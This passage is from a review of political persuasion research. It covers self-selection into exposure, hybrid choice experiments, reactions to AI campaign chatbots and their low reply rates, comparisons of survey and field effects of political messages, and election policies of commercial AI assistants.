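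The error can have opposite signs for two outcomes of the same conversation. As in the petition experiments, supporters may change their attitudes less than other people but their behaviour more. If supporters are also the people who choose to talk with a campaign's chatbot, the shortcut will overstate the chatbot's effect on attitudes and understate its effect on signing.

Take-up also matters when a campaign chooses a format. In the UK study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Assuming that people who engage are as persuadable as everyone else, the conversation has the larger total effect only if the number of people who hold it is at least 66% (1/1.52) of the number who would read the message.

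### Experiments that let people choose

A standard survey experiment cannot separate T from D, because nobody in it gets to decline. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, proposed adding a group of participants who choose for themselves whether to see the message. With random assignment to the groups, this group's mean answer differs from the control group's only because some of its members chose the message, which gives

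T = (mean in choice group − mean in control group) / p

D = (mean in treatment group − mean in choice group) / (1 − p)

Suppose the control group averages 50, the treatment group 58 and the choice group 53.2, and 20% of the choice group picks the message. Then T is 3.2/0.2 = 16 and D is 4.8/0.8 = 6, as in the row for curious people above. The 3.2-point gap between the choice and control groups is the effect of the offer.

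The drawback is that the estimate is least precise when few people choose the message, which is usual in real life. Dividing by 0.2, for example, multiplies any random error by five. CRAN's *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, the guide to a software package for these calculations, includes an example about Republicans' ratings of Barack Obama. The estimated effect for people who would choose the treatment is −9.5 points with a standard error of 13.1, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −35 to 16.

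Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson used a similar design to study partisan media. They randomly assigned half of their participants to liberal, conservative or entertainment content and let the other half pick one of the three. With three options, the subtraction no longer works, because the choice group mixes people who picked different things and one cannot tell from its average how much each kind of person responded. In a separate experiment, they asked people what they would prefer before assigning them, but this relies on people knowing what they would pick.

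*Persuading the enemy* (de Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues, 2019) combined forced and chosen exposure. In an online survey, the researchers asked 7,298 Americans whether they would rather read an article from Fox News (which leans conservative), MSNBC (which leans liberal) or the Food Network (an entertainment channel). Participants then answered demographic questions and did distraction tasks, so that the first answer would influence later choices less. Half of them then got a random article, and the other half chose one. The Fox and MSNBC articles were almost identical, except that Fox's opposed legalising marijuana and MSNBC's supported it. Finally, everyone answered ten questions about drug policy, which the researchers combined into one scale.

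### What happened with partisan media

Among participants who could choose what to read, Fox readers ended up 16 points more conservative on a 0–100 scale than MSNBC readers. Most of this gap can't be an effect of the articles, because Republicans mostly chose Fox and Democrats were most likely to choose MSNBC. Comparing participants who were randomly assigned articles isolates the articles' effect.

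| Outlet people said they preferred | Effect of reading Fox instead of MSNBC | Made the same choice when given one |
|---|---|---|
| Food Network | 4 points | 81% |
| Fox News | 3.5 points | 84% |
| MSNBC | 1.8 points (not significant) | 82% |

People who preferred the Food Network to either news outlet were persuaded most. This is worrying for anyone who extrapolates from forced exposure, since the most persuadable people are the least likely to see the message. But the differences between the groups are small. Weighted by how many people chose each outlet, the effects average about 3.2 points for everyone and 2.8 for people who chose either news outlet. Ignoring the differences in persuadability would thus have inflated the estimate by little more than a tenth, whereas counting the 30% who chose the Food Network as exposed would have inflated it by over 40%.

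In real life, far more than 30% would avoid the news. When De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues offered several entertainment articles in a pretest, so many people chose one that the full study would have needed a larger sample than the researchers could afford, so they went back to offering a single entertainment article. The share of people who avoid politics in such an experiment therefore depends on what else the researchers offer.

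The results also depend on trusting people's stated preferences, and 16% to 19% of those who got to choose picked something other than their stated preference. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about these people, none of the effects is statistically significant. Even a 1-point deviation on the 0–100 scale would make the effect among people who preferred entertainment compatible with zero. The researchers think large deviations are unlikely, but the experiment can't rule them out.

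The study also found that forced exposure to news from the other side can moderate opinion, contrary to the usual worry about such news. If Fox and MSNBC readers had swapped articles, the gap between them would have shrunk by about a third, to 10 points. People tend not to make that swap, so the moderating effect appears in the experiment but rarely in public opinion.

Using other messages, Leeper (2017) similarly found in *How Does Treatment Self-Selection Affect Inferences About Political Communication?* that random assignment hides how effects differ between people who would choose different messages. He added that these choices are complicated, which makes them hard to imitate in a survey.

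One way to avoid the menu problem is to measure how much people mind seeing a message, rather than which alternatives they prefer. Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, asked 883 Americans on Prolific for the lowest payment they would accept to watch a one-minute advertisement. The computer then drew a payment at random, almost always $1, and only people who had asked for less could take part. Their best strategy was to answer honestly, because asking for too much risked missing an acceptable payment and asking for too little risked having to watch for less than they wanted.

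Participants then watched an advertisement for gun control, one against it, or a road safety film. The advertisement against gun control lowered support for gun control by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and the effect was nearly the same among willing and reluctant viewers, so the average was a good estimate of the effect on willing viewers. The advertisement for gun control had no significant average effect, but among the most willing third of viewers it raised the priority they gave the issue by a third of a rank out of five. It had no effect among the least willing. A campaign that looked only at the average effect would have discarded an advertisement that worked on the people most likely to watch it.

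That last result is fragile because the confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.66 and the study looked at several groups and outcomes. The method also leaves out people who hate advertisements so much that $1 is not enough. But campaigns do use the standard test to make decisions. Srinivasan notes that Future Forward, a group supporting Kamala Harris in 2024, tested over 4,000 advertisements in randomized experiments to guide $700 million of spending.

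Across these studies, reluctant people seemed easier to persuade in one case, harder in another and no different in a third, so the studies don't support a general correction for self-selection. The share of people who engage is easier to measure than this difference in persuadability and, when it is low, usually matters more.

### Would people talk to a campaign's chatbot?

A campaign that uses AI to persuade voters has to get them to start a conversation before the AI can make any argument, and what they think of the invitation may affect whether they do. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch studied reactions to such invitations in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom, recruited through Prolific in February and March 2026.

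Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read a description of outreach by a campaign that disagreed with them on it. The description varied whether the contact would come from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether it aimed to inform or to persuade. Nobody talked with a campaigner or a chatbot, so the answers are reactions to an imagined contact. The table shows the average differences on seven-point scales.

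| Outcome | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of human (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18 (n.s.) / −0.23 | 0.02 (n.s.) / −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| Perceived threat to one's freedom | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.19 / 0.27 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.38 / 0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.48 |

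(n.s. = not statistically significant)

People disliked both openly persuasive outreach and outreach by AI. Persuasion mainly made them feel that their freedom to hold an opinion was under threat, while AI seemed an improper way to campaign and did more damage to the organisation's image. But learning they would talk to a chatbot did not make people less willing to take part. The confidence intervals rule out a drop of much more than 0.2 points in either country.

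Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that willingness was already too low to fall much further, averaging 3.58 in the US and 3.80 in the UK. This explanation is not very convincing, because those averages are only slightly below the midpoint of 4 and the persuasive aim did lower willingness in the UK. A simpler reading is that AI puts people off campaigns in general without making them refuse a particular conversation. The results might also be milder for a campaign on the respondent's own side or an issue they cared less about.

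Some people may prefer a chatbot to a human. In the UK, people who usually avoid political conversations reacted more favourably to a chatbot, relative to a human, than other people did. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group aligned with the Democrats, argues in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that chatbots may reach voters who would never talk to a stranger at the door. If she is right, AI campaigning would have a different audience from canvassing, and a campaign could not use one audience to estimate the other.

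In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent also made it less persuasive to people who did talk to it. In one version, participants saw a card before the chat with the chatbot's instructions word for word. The researchers chose 60 UK policy positions because chatbots had been unusually persuasive on them before, so the reduction may differ on other issues. In Zaller's terms, disclosure can therefore lower both the chance that people receive a message and the chance that they accept it.

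### Reply rates in the 2026 midterms

In practice, people reply much less often than an average willingness of 3.6 out of 7 might suggest. In the 2026 US midterm campaigns, firms sent voters text messages inviting them to chat with an AI agent that drew on campaign material. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that trains such agents, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million messages and had over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per 100 messages. These are the vendor's own figures, and the rate per voter could be higher if some people received several messages. Ace Parsi's congressional campaign in West Virginia reported a similar rate, with about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or 1.7%.

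According to Vector, 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, far longer than the nine minutes typical in the UK study. But an hour of texting involves less than an hour of attention, because people put their phones down between messages and the agent often answers with a delay while another program checks its reply. By Vector's figures, between 3,500 and 7,000 people talked for that long, or roughly one or two for every thousand messages sent.

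With a reply rate of 1.7%, even a very persuasive chatbot has little effect on the average voter it contacts. If everyone who replied moved from 0 to 100 on an attitude scale, the average across all voters contacted would rise by 1.7 points. If they moved by 9.4 points, as in the UK study, it would rise by 0.16. The people who reply are also not a random sample. Some may be supporters who enjoy hearing from the campaign, and others may want an argument. We can't tell from the reply rates alone which group is larger.

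When so few people reply, it is also risky to assume that an offer has no effect on those who decline it. If an unwanted text lowered opinion of the candidate by 0.17 points among the 98% who didn't reply, the loss would cancel the gain from everyone who did. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results make some loss plausible, but their participants had to read the description for at least ten seconds, whereas many voters probably delete the text without noticing that AI was involved.

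### If engagement rises

These figures may reflect a new and clumsy use of the technology. People who ignore a text from a stranger may talk willingly with an assistant they use every day. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, including to talk about politics. Someone who asks a chatbot which party has the better housing policy has started the conversation without prompting from a campaign. People on social media also bring chatbots into public arguments, where others read answers they didn't ask for.

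This is a good reason not to treat 1% or 2% as a permanent limit. A campaign can also pay to recruit people through advertisements, as Chen and colleagues considered. But a high rate of use does not by itself mean a high rate of exposure to persuasion, because most requests to an assistant have nothing to do with politics. An assistant that answers a question about housing also usually hasn't been instructed to move the user towards a fixed position, as the chatbots in these experiments were.

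Response to campaign texting might instead decline as more campaigns adopt it. Part of the current response may be due to novelty, and people are probably less willing to engage when six political chatbots text them than when one does. People in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's study also said that AI outreach would make them more inclined to avoid campaigns in future.

If engagement rises, the forced-exposure effect becomes a better guide to the effect of the offer, because fewer people are left out and those who take part are more like everyone else. But the effect of the offer need not grow in proportion to take-up. In the earlier example with a survey effect of 8 pp, raising take-up from 20% to 100% multiplies the effect of the offer by five, from 1.6 to 8 pp, if persuadability is unrelated to engagement. If curious people had engaged first, the effect would rise only two and a half times,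 from 3.2 to 8 pp, because the newcomers are harder to persuade. If the first users were people who already agreed, it would rise twentyfold, from 0.4 to 8 pp, which nobody could have predicted from the early users alone.

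## Similar messages tested in surveys and in the field

Low engagement explains why most people never take in a campaign's message. To learn whether the message works as well outside a survey on the people who do take it in, researchers have to test similar messages in both settings. Ideally, the test outside the survey is a field experiment, a randomised study in which people encounter the message in ordinary life, often without knowing they are being studied. Comparisons between surveys and the field are rare, and the best ones concern news articles and advertisements rather than AI.

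### Two announcements in the news

Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, used two US government announcements that they knew about in advance. The trustees of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, were due to report on its finances in April 2007, and the immigration service was due to launch a new citizenship test in October 2008.

Before each announcement, the researchers ran survey experiments that gave some participants its main facts. About 1,300 people took part in the Medicare experiments, run by the polling firms Polimetrix and Knowledge Networks. The treatment groups read that Medicare's fund would run out in 2018 and the fund for Social Security, the state pension, in 2040. In the citizenship experiment, 280 of 584 people saw a short news item about the new test, with a photograph of immigrants taking the oath of allegiance.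 After the announcements, the firms asked the same questions again, mostly of people who had not received the facts in the survey.

In the surveys, the facts raised the share of correct answers by 15 to 22 percentage points, but the real announcements had no detectable effect on the public as a whole. The share who knew that Medicare would run out first was 47% before the announcement and 45% after it in the Polimetrix survey, and the share who knew about the new test went from 25% to 26%.

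This contrast is less striking than it looks, because only about 30% of the Polimetrix sample mainly used a news source that had reported the Medicare dates. If those people had learned as much from the news as participants learned from the survey, the public average would have risen by 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 percentage points. The Polimetrix comparison followed 163 people and had a standard error of about 4 points, so it would probably have missed a rise of that size.

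Barabas and Jerit therefore also compared the change among people likely to have seen the coverage with the change among everyone else.

| Outcome | Effect in the survey (pp) | Effect of the news on people exposed to it (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: Medicare, Polimetrix | 15 | 13 |
| Knowledge: Medicare, Knowledge Networks | 22 | 9 |
| Knowledge: citizenship test | 15 | 11 |
| Belief: Medicare in crisis, Polimetrix | 11 | 8 (n.s.) |
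| Belief: Medicare benefits at risk, Knowledge Networks | 4 (n.s.) | −6 (n.s.) |
| Belief: immigrants don't take jobs | 6 | 2 (n.s.) |

(n.s. = not statistically significant. The three effects of the news on knowledge are significant only by a lenient standard.)

On average, the exposed people learned about two-thirds as much as the survey participants (11 points against 17), but their beliefs hardly changed (1 point against 7). Barabas and Jerit concluded that people in ordinary life absorb facts without thinking through what follows from them. A simpler explanation is possible, since both effects were about 6 points smaller among the exposed people than in the survey. The effect on beliefs may have been near zero only because it was smaller in the survey to begin with.

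The size of the drop is also uncertain. Combining the three comparisons for each outcome, with more weight on the more precise ones, gives a drop of about 7 points for both knowledge and beliefs. The 95% intervals run from −3 to 17 points for knowledge and from −1 to 15 for beliefs. Both include zero, so the news may have worked as well as the survey on people who were exposed to it. Barabas and Jerit call the differences large but statistically marginal, and describe low statistical power as the study's more serious weakness.

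Part of the drop may come from how the researchers measured exposure. The largest gap, 22 points against 9, is from the Knowledge Networks survey, which did not ask about news sources, so they used a college degree as a substitute for exposure. Many graduates will have missed the story and some other people will have seen it, which would make the estimated effect too small. The researchers argue that exposure cannot explain this gap because they had identified people whose news source carried the facts, but they could not do that in this survey. Even in the other surveys, someone who mainly watches a certain channel could easily have missed one item on it.

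### The same articles in a laboratory and at home

Three years later, Barabas and Jerit improved on this design by randomising the setting as well. In *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) randomly assigned 12,000 registered voters around Tallahassee, Florida, to a laboratory or a field experiment. The researchers invited the laboratory group to a university computer room and paid $30 to those who came. There, half read four stories about state politics from the local newspaper, and everyone answered a questionnaire. In the field group, half the households received a free Sunday subscription to the same newspaper, which carried the same stories. About two weeks after the first free paper, the researchers posted the questionnaire to everyone in the field group.

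Most of the stories criticized Governor Rick Scott's plans to cut state jobs and benefits. In the laboratory, reading them lowered approval of Scott by 9 points and support for his tax cuts by 13 points. At home, approval rose by 1 point and support for the tax cuts fell by 3 points, but neither change was statistically significant.

The gap was larger on questions that closely matched the stories. On the eight questions that at least three of the four stories touched on, the average effect, ignoring direction, was almost 8 points in the laboratory and 1 point at home. Counting only movement in the same direction as in the laboratory, the average effect at home was about half a point. On the other nine questions, the average effect, again ignoring direction, was about 2 points in both places, which random error alone could produce.

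This is a much steeper drop than in the 2010 study, but the 2010 estimate covers people likely to have seen the news, whereas the Tallahassee estimate covers everyone who was offered the newspaper, including those who threw it away. The people at home also answered days or weeks after reading. Among those who returned the questionnaire in the first week, three of the four significant gaps between laboratory and home disappeared. Jerit and colleagues take this as a sign that the delay explains some of the difference, though people chose when to reply.

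The samples may have differed too, since only 7% of those invited came to the laboratory and 19% of the field group returned the questionnaire. The researchers adjusted for demographic traits, and the results hardly changed.

According to a footnote in the paper, effects in the laboratory and at home had a correlation of only 0.21 across the 17 questions, or 0.43 among people who replied early. These correlations measure whether one set of articles affected the same opinions most in both places, even if the sizes of the effects differed. With 17 data points, the 95% intervals run from about −0.30 to 0.63 and from −0.06 to 0.75, so they are consistent with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. An experiment with a single treatment also cannot show whether the same message works best in both places, which a campaign choosing between messages needs to know.

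In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* (2015), Alexander Coppock and Donald Green reanalysed pairs of laboratory and field experiments from across the social sciences and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the laboratory and field effects. They warned that the pairs were not a systematic sample and that selective publication could have distorted the result.

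The two correlations don't necessarily conflict. Coppock and Green compared studies of very different treatments, and effects are easier to rank correctly when some are large and others are close to zero. In Tallahassee, only one of the 17 effects at home was statistically significant, a 6-point fall in the share who preferred spending cuts to higher taxes. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so there may have been little real variation for the laboratory results to predict.

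### What campaigns achieve in real elections

Field experiments on election campaigns generally find very small effects on how people vote. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones, including door-to-door canvassing in races for president, senator and governor. The best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Campaigns that contacted people months ahead sometimes changed minds at first, but the effect had faded by election day. Campaigns also had some success when they faced a candidate with unusually unpopular positions and put great effort into finding persuadable voters.

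The direction of an effect can also change in the field. For *Pounding the Pavement*, Panagopoulos, Krasno and colleagues (2026) sent canvassers to talk to voters about campaign finance reform. The canvassers who argued against reform may have increased support for it, and the visits made voters who disagreed with them consider the issue more important.

Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), in *Does digital advertising affect vote choice?*, used official election results instead of surveys. Shortly before the 2018 congressional elections, they randomly assigned 210 ZIP codes in Florida to one of two Facebook and Instagram advertisements about gun control, or to none. A political group aligned with the Democrats produced the advertisements and spent $30,000 running each one. The researchers then compared the Democrats' share of the vote across 853 precincts. The estimated effect of the advertisements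 on that share was −0.04 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.85.

They combined this result with three earlier trials of digital advertising, two of which had measured opinions in follow-up surveys.

| Trial | Effect (pp) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Republican candidate for a US state legislature | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| US campaign randomised by municipality | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Christian Democrats in a German election | 0.9 | 0.6 |
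| Florida advertisements | −0.04 | 0.85 |
| All four combined | 0.7 | 0.4 |

No single trial found a significant effect, but together they suggest a small positive one. Coppock and colleagues calculated that with an effect of 0.7 points, the Florida campaign, which cost about $100,000, would have gained a vote for every $8.68 spent. Television advertising costs far more, about $200 per vote according to an estimate used by Hewitt and colleagues. At that price, $100,000 would have bought 500 votes among the roughly 823,000 voters in the targeted areas, which corresponds to an effect of 0.03 points. The Florida trial's standard error is nearly 30 times as large, so the trial was too imprecise to distinguish this effect from zero.

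The trial also does not show that the advertisements failed to persuade the people who watched them. The advertisements received about 1.1 million views of at least three seconds, the point at which viewers could skip them, but only 118,000 full views, or one for every seven voters. Even if each full view had gone to a different voter and those voters had moved by an average of 2.3 points, the highest average in Hewitt and colleagues' archive of campaigns' survey tests, the overall effect would have been about 0.3 points. An experiment of this size would almost certainly have failed to detect it.

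*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising affects voter turnout* (Aggarwal et al., 2023) reports a much larger trial, which measured whether people voted. It tested an $8.9 million campaign against Donald Trump in five battleground states in 2020. Over eight months, people in the treatment group saw an average of 754 advertisements. The campaign had no detectable effect on average turnout. Turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and fell by about 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between these two effects was barely statistically significant.

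In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen users, out of a sample of about 63,000, for the six weeks before the vote. They found no detectable effect on knowledge, opinions of the candidates, turnout or donations. However, because they removed both parties' advertisements at once, they measured only the combined effect. If each side's advertisements had moved the same people by a point in opposite directions, the experiment would have found no effect, even though a party that stopped advertising alone would have lost ground. Most of the presidential advertisements also went to the parties' own supporters, who had little room to move further towards their candidate.

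None of this evidence gives a reliable ratio between survey effects and field effects. Advertisements moved vote choice by 0.8 to 2.3 points on average in the survey archive and by an estimated 0.7 points in the digital field trials. The survey figure is for one complete viewing, measured immediately, whereas the field figure covers whole campaigns and includes people who never saw an advertisement. The trials also tested different advertisements in different elections.

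### How much of the shrinkage is real

Effects can seem to shrink in the field because the original studies exaggerated them. This happens when studies are small and journals prefer significant results. Suppose a reminder letter raises attendance at a clinic by 2 percentage points, and many researchers test it in trials with a standard error of 2 points. A result is significant only if the estimate is above about 3.9 points, which happens by luck in about 17% of trials. If journals publish only those, the average published effect is about 5 points. A large trial would find about 2 points, and the effect would seem to have shrunk by 60% even though it hadn't changed. If the standard error were 0.5 points, almost every trial would be significant and the published average would be very close to 2 points.

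*RCTs to Scale* (2022), by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, compares nudge trials published in academic journals with all 126 trials run by two large nudge units in the United States, which covered 23 million people. Nudges are small changes, such as reminders or reworded letters, that make people more likely to do something. They raised the share of people who acted by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the published trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

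Anyone who took these averages at face value would conclude that nudges lose 84% of their effect in large-scale use. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that selective publication, made worse by low statistical power, explains about 70% of the 7.3-point gap, or 5.1 points. Without it, the journal average would have been about 3.6 points, and the loss would be about 61%. Most of the remaining gap came from differences between the nudges themselves, such as their subject and how they worked. There was thus little sign that the same nudge becomes much weaker at scale. (Both sets of trials observed real behaviour, so this comparison does not show what happens between a survey and the field.)

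Comparisons in persuasion research should therefore take their survey figure from large studies or complete records. The archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed meets this standard because it contains every relevant test that campaigns ran with the firm Swayable in 2018 and 2020, whatever the result. The UK study of 707 issues was also large enough that selective publication is a minor concern for its main average. If chatbots have much smaller effects in the field than the 9.4 points in that study, exaggeration by small studies will not be a good explanation for the difference.

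Low power can mislead in the other direction when the field trial is the smaller study. The Florida experiment had only a 21% chance of detecting an effect of 1 point. A reader who compares a significant survey effect with an insignificant field effect may therefore conclude that the effect shrank in the field when the difference is only noise.

### Whether survey rankings hold in the field

Campaigns test advertisements in surveys mainly to pick the best one. In the Swayable archive of 617 advertisements, the standard deviation of the true effects was about half the average effect. An advertisement one standard deviation above average is therefore about 50% more persuasive than the average one, at least in a survey.

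Hewitt and colleagues simulated how many votes a campaign could gain by testing its advertisements in surveys. They assumed that every advertisement's effect shrinks by the same proportion between the survey and election day, and that a typical campaign pays $200 per vote. Under these assumptions, a campaign should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on making and testing several advertisements. Testing would add about 1,600 votes to the 5,000 that a campaign with $1 million would win without it, and about 15,200 to the 25,000 that a campaign with $5 million would win.

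To Hewitt and colleagues' knowledge, nobody had tested the assumption of proportional shrinkage when they published in 2024. None of the field trials described above tests it, because each compared too few messages. Hewitt and colleagues cite O'Keefe's work on attitudes and behaviour and Coppock and Green's review as encouraging, but neither compares a survey ranking of advertisements with their effects on real votes. Hewitt and colleagues also reanalysed studies that had retested advertisements after six months, also in surveys, and found that the advertisements that did better the first time tended to do better again.

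The main obstacle is the size of the experiment required. Suppose two advertisements differ by 1 percentage point in a survey. With a standard deviation of 50 points for a yes-or-no vote, the standard error of the difference between two groups of n people is

SE = 50 × √(2/n)

An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if its standard error is about 1/2.8 of the difference, which takes around 39,000 people per advertisement. If the effects and the difference between them are a tenth as large in the field, the experiment needs 10² = 100 times as many people, or 3.9 million per advertisement. Data on how people voted before could reduce this number considerably, but individual votes are secret, so a study using official results has to compare whole precincts, which makes its estimates less precise.

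Survey tests can be worth the money even if their rankings are mediocre. Suppose the $5 million campaign spends 12% of its budget on testing, and the true survey effects have a correlation r with the true field effects. The benefit of choosing the better advertisement is roughly proportional to r. The simulated gains imply that testing pays for itself if r is above about 0.17. For the $1 million campaign, the threshold is about 0.28. The Tallahassee correlation of 0.21 lies between the two, although it is for questions rather than messages.

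A survey that makes everyone watch to the end could rank advertisements wrongly, because it misses differences in how many full views each one gets for the same money. In the Florida data, $30,000 bought 70,000 full views of the advertisement about armed teachers and 48,000 of the one about a school lockdown. Part of the reason is that 11.5% of people who saw the first three seconds of the teachers advertisement watched to the end, compared with 9.2% for the other. If only full views persuade, the lockdown advertisement would have to be 47% more persuasive per view to gain as many votes for the same money, a difference of about one standard deviation of persuasiveness in the Swayable archive.

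The effects of different advertisements may also fade at different rates. Hewitt and colleagues note that an advertisement with a weaker immediate effect could be the better choice if its effect lasts longer, and that there is little evidence on how much these rates vary.

A ranking of advertisements from one election can also be wrong for the next. The archive allowed 39 checks of whether a feature of an advertisement, such as a positive tone or a female speaker, predicted its effect in more than one set of elections. The link was statistically significant and in the same direction every time in only one of the 39. A campaign therefore has good reason to test its advertisements during its own race instead of copying what worked two years earlier.

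Sometimes the delivery of a message matters more than its content, and a survey of message texts cannot measure that effect. *What Persuades Voters?* reports a field experiment in a local US election in 2010 that varied how voters were contacted and what information they received. Personal contact with the candidate persuaded them, apparently because a visit takes up the candidate's time and is therefore a sign of quality. If that explanation is right, a chatbot could repeat everything the candidate says without having the same effect, because an automated message takes almost no time to send.

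### Field tests of automated persuaders

Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero applies to general elections, not to all persuasion. In other field experiments, which *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) summarises, the same two researchers found that fairly short conversations with canvassers reduced prejudice against minorities for months. In this method, called deep canvassing, canvassers listen without judging and exchange personal stories with the voter. The method is expensive because it needs trained people at the door.

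Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, tested whether software could do deep canvassing on social media. Their agent talked with people about prejudice against transgender people, using scripts based on those from the original door-to-door study. It detected the topic of a reply and sent a matching message, such as another person's story, from a fixed set. This made it much less flexible than the language models in recent survey experiments.

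After statistical adjustments, the agent had a positive and significant effect on attitudes. But different shares of the treatment and control groups dropped out, which undermines the comparison. The researchers therefore calculated the range of possible effects under different assumptions about the people who dropped out, and this range included zero.

Drop-out can quickly widen such a range, as an invented example shows. Two groups start with 100 people each. In the treatment group, 60 people finish, and 33 of them (55%) hold a favourable view. In the control group, 80 finish, and 40 of them (50%) do. The apparent effect is 5 points, but the 80 control finishers include 20 people who would have quit during the treatment. If all 20 have unfavourable views, the fair comparison is with the other 60 finishers, 40 of whom (67%) have favourable views, and the effect is −12 points. If all 20 have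 favourable views, only 20 of the other 60 (33%) do, and the effect is +22 points.

Survey experiments on similar conversations keep participants more easily because they pay people to finish. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had a language model hold such a conversation with some of 1,108 US adults, while the control group talked about smartphones. Prejudice fell by 0.12 standard deviations immediately afterwards. In *Can AI help reduce prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o for conversations about transgender rights that appealed to each participant's moral values.

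An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would be hard to confirm on social media, even if it did not shrink. If answers follow a bell curve and people in the treatment group are only a tenth less likely to finish the study than people in the control group, the true effect could be up to about 0.2 standard deviations above or below the estimate. A field trial of AI persuasion therefore has to keep people in the study or measure something that doesn't depend on their answering questions, such as what they do on the platform.

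*Taming Toxic Talk* used chatbots to talk with people who had posted toxic comments online, to try to change their behaviour. Users were willing to talk, and careful design could get them to reflect on their behaviour. But the researchers describe the evidence that such conversations reduce toxic content as mixed. A good conversation is therefore not enough to show that behaviour will change, even among people who choose to take part.

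*The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) shows how researchers could match the two settings more closely. The researchers paid Facebook to show posts to about a million people in 18 clusters of ZIP codes. Within each cluster, they randomised whether a post appeared with supportive comments, opposing comments, one of each, or none, and users did not know they were in an experiment. They then ran a survey experiment on Prolific with the same design, images and comments to measure beliefs, attitudes and costly actions outside the platform. The study tested comments, not conversations with an AI, but the same approach would work for a chatbot. Researchers could randomly offer the same chatbot to users of a real service and to survey participants, and record the same outcome in both groups, such as signing a petition. If they tested several versions of the chatbot, they could also check whether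 the most persuasive version in the survey is also the most persuasive in the real service.

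## Influence inside chatbots, feeds and advertising systems in use

A survey experiment can accurately measure the effect of a message that hardly anyone receives in that form in ordinary use. A trial that offered the same chatbot to survey participants and to users of a real service would keep the message constant, but messages seldom stay constant in ordinary use. A commercial assistant answers whatever its user asks, within its maker's rules. A feed ranks hundreds of posts, and an advertising platform selects who sees which advertisement.

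### Assistants that nobody told to persuade

In most AI persuasion studies, researchers choose the topic and the AI's position in advance. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, assigned participants from Prolific to one of two topics, the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. One of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, then argued for its assigned position, and the survey moved participants on after 500 seconds.

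In September 2026, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). He asked for a list of the races, explained that he usually votes Republican unless the candidate belongs to Donald Trump's movement, and said he leans left on refugees. ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare the candidates on criteria he chose.

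That reply follows company policy. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) promises politically neutral answers and bans political advertisements and mass campaign messaging. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI Election Policy*, compared the leading companies' rules and found four ways of handling election questions: adding facts from a trusted source, answering neutrally, sending the user elsewhere, and refusing. They did not test whether the rules work. But when a chatbot refuses or redirects, it makes no argument whose effect could be measured, however persuasive the same model is in a survey experiment.

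An assistant that does answer can still influence people through what it includes and leaves out. Potter, Lai and colleagues provided early evidence of this in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024). They had 935 registered US voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. Nobody had instructed the models to favour anyone, but the Democrat's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Only 18 participants would have to switch from the Republican to the Democrat to produce this change. The study measured it by comparing the same people before and after the conversations, so some of it may be ordinary fluctuation in their answers.

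In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues asked 2,858 people in the UK to rate true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. Participants then researched two of the four topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Both groups came to believe more of the true claims and fewer of the false ones, to almost exactly the same extent. The result held when the researchers prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive, according to *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary by UK AISI, the government institute that ran the study.

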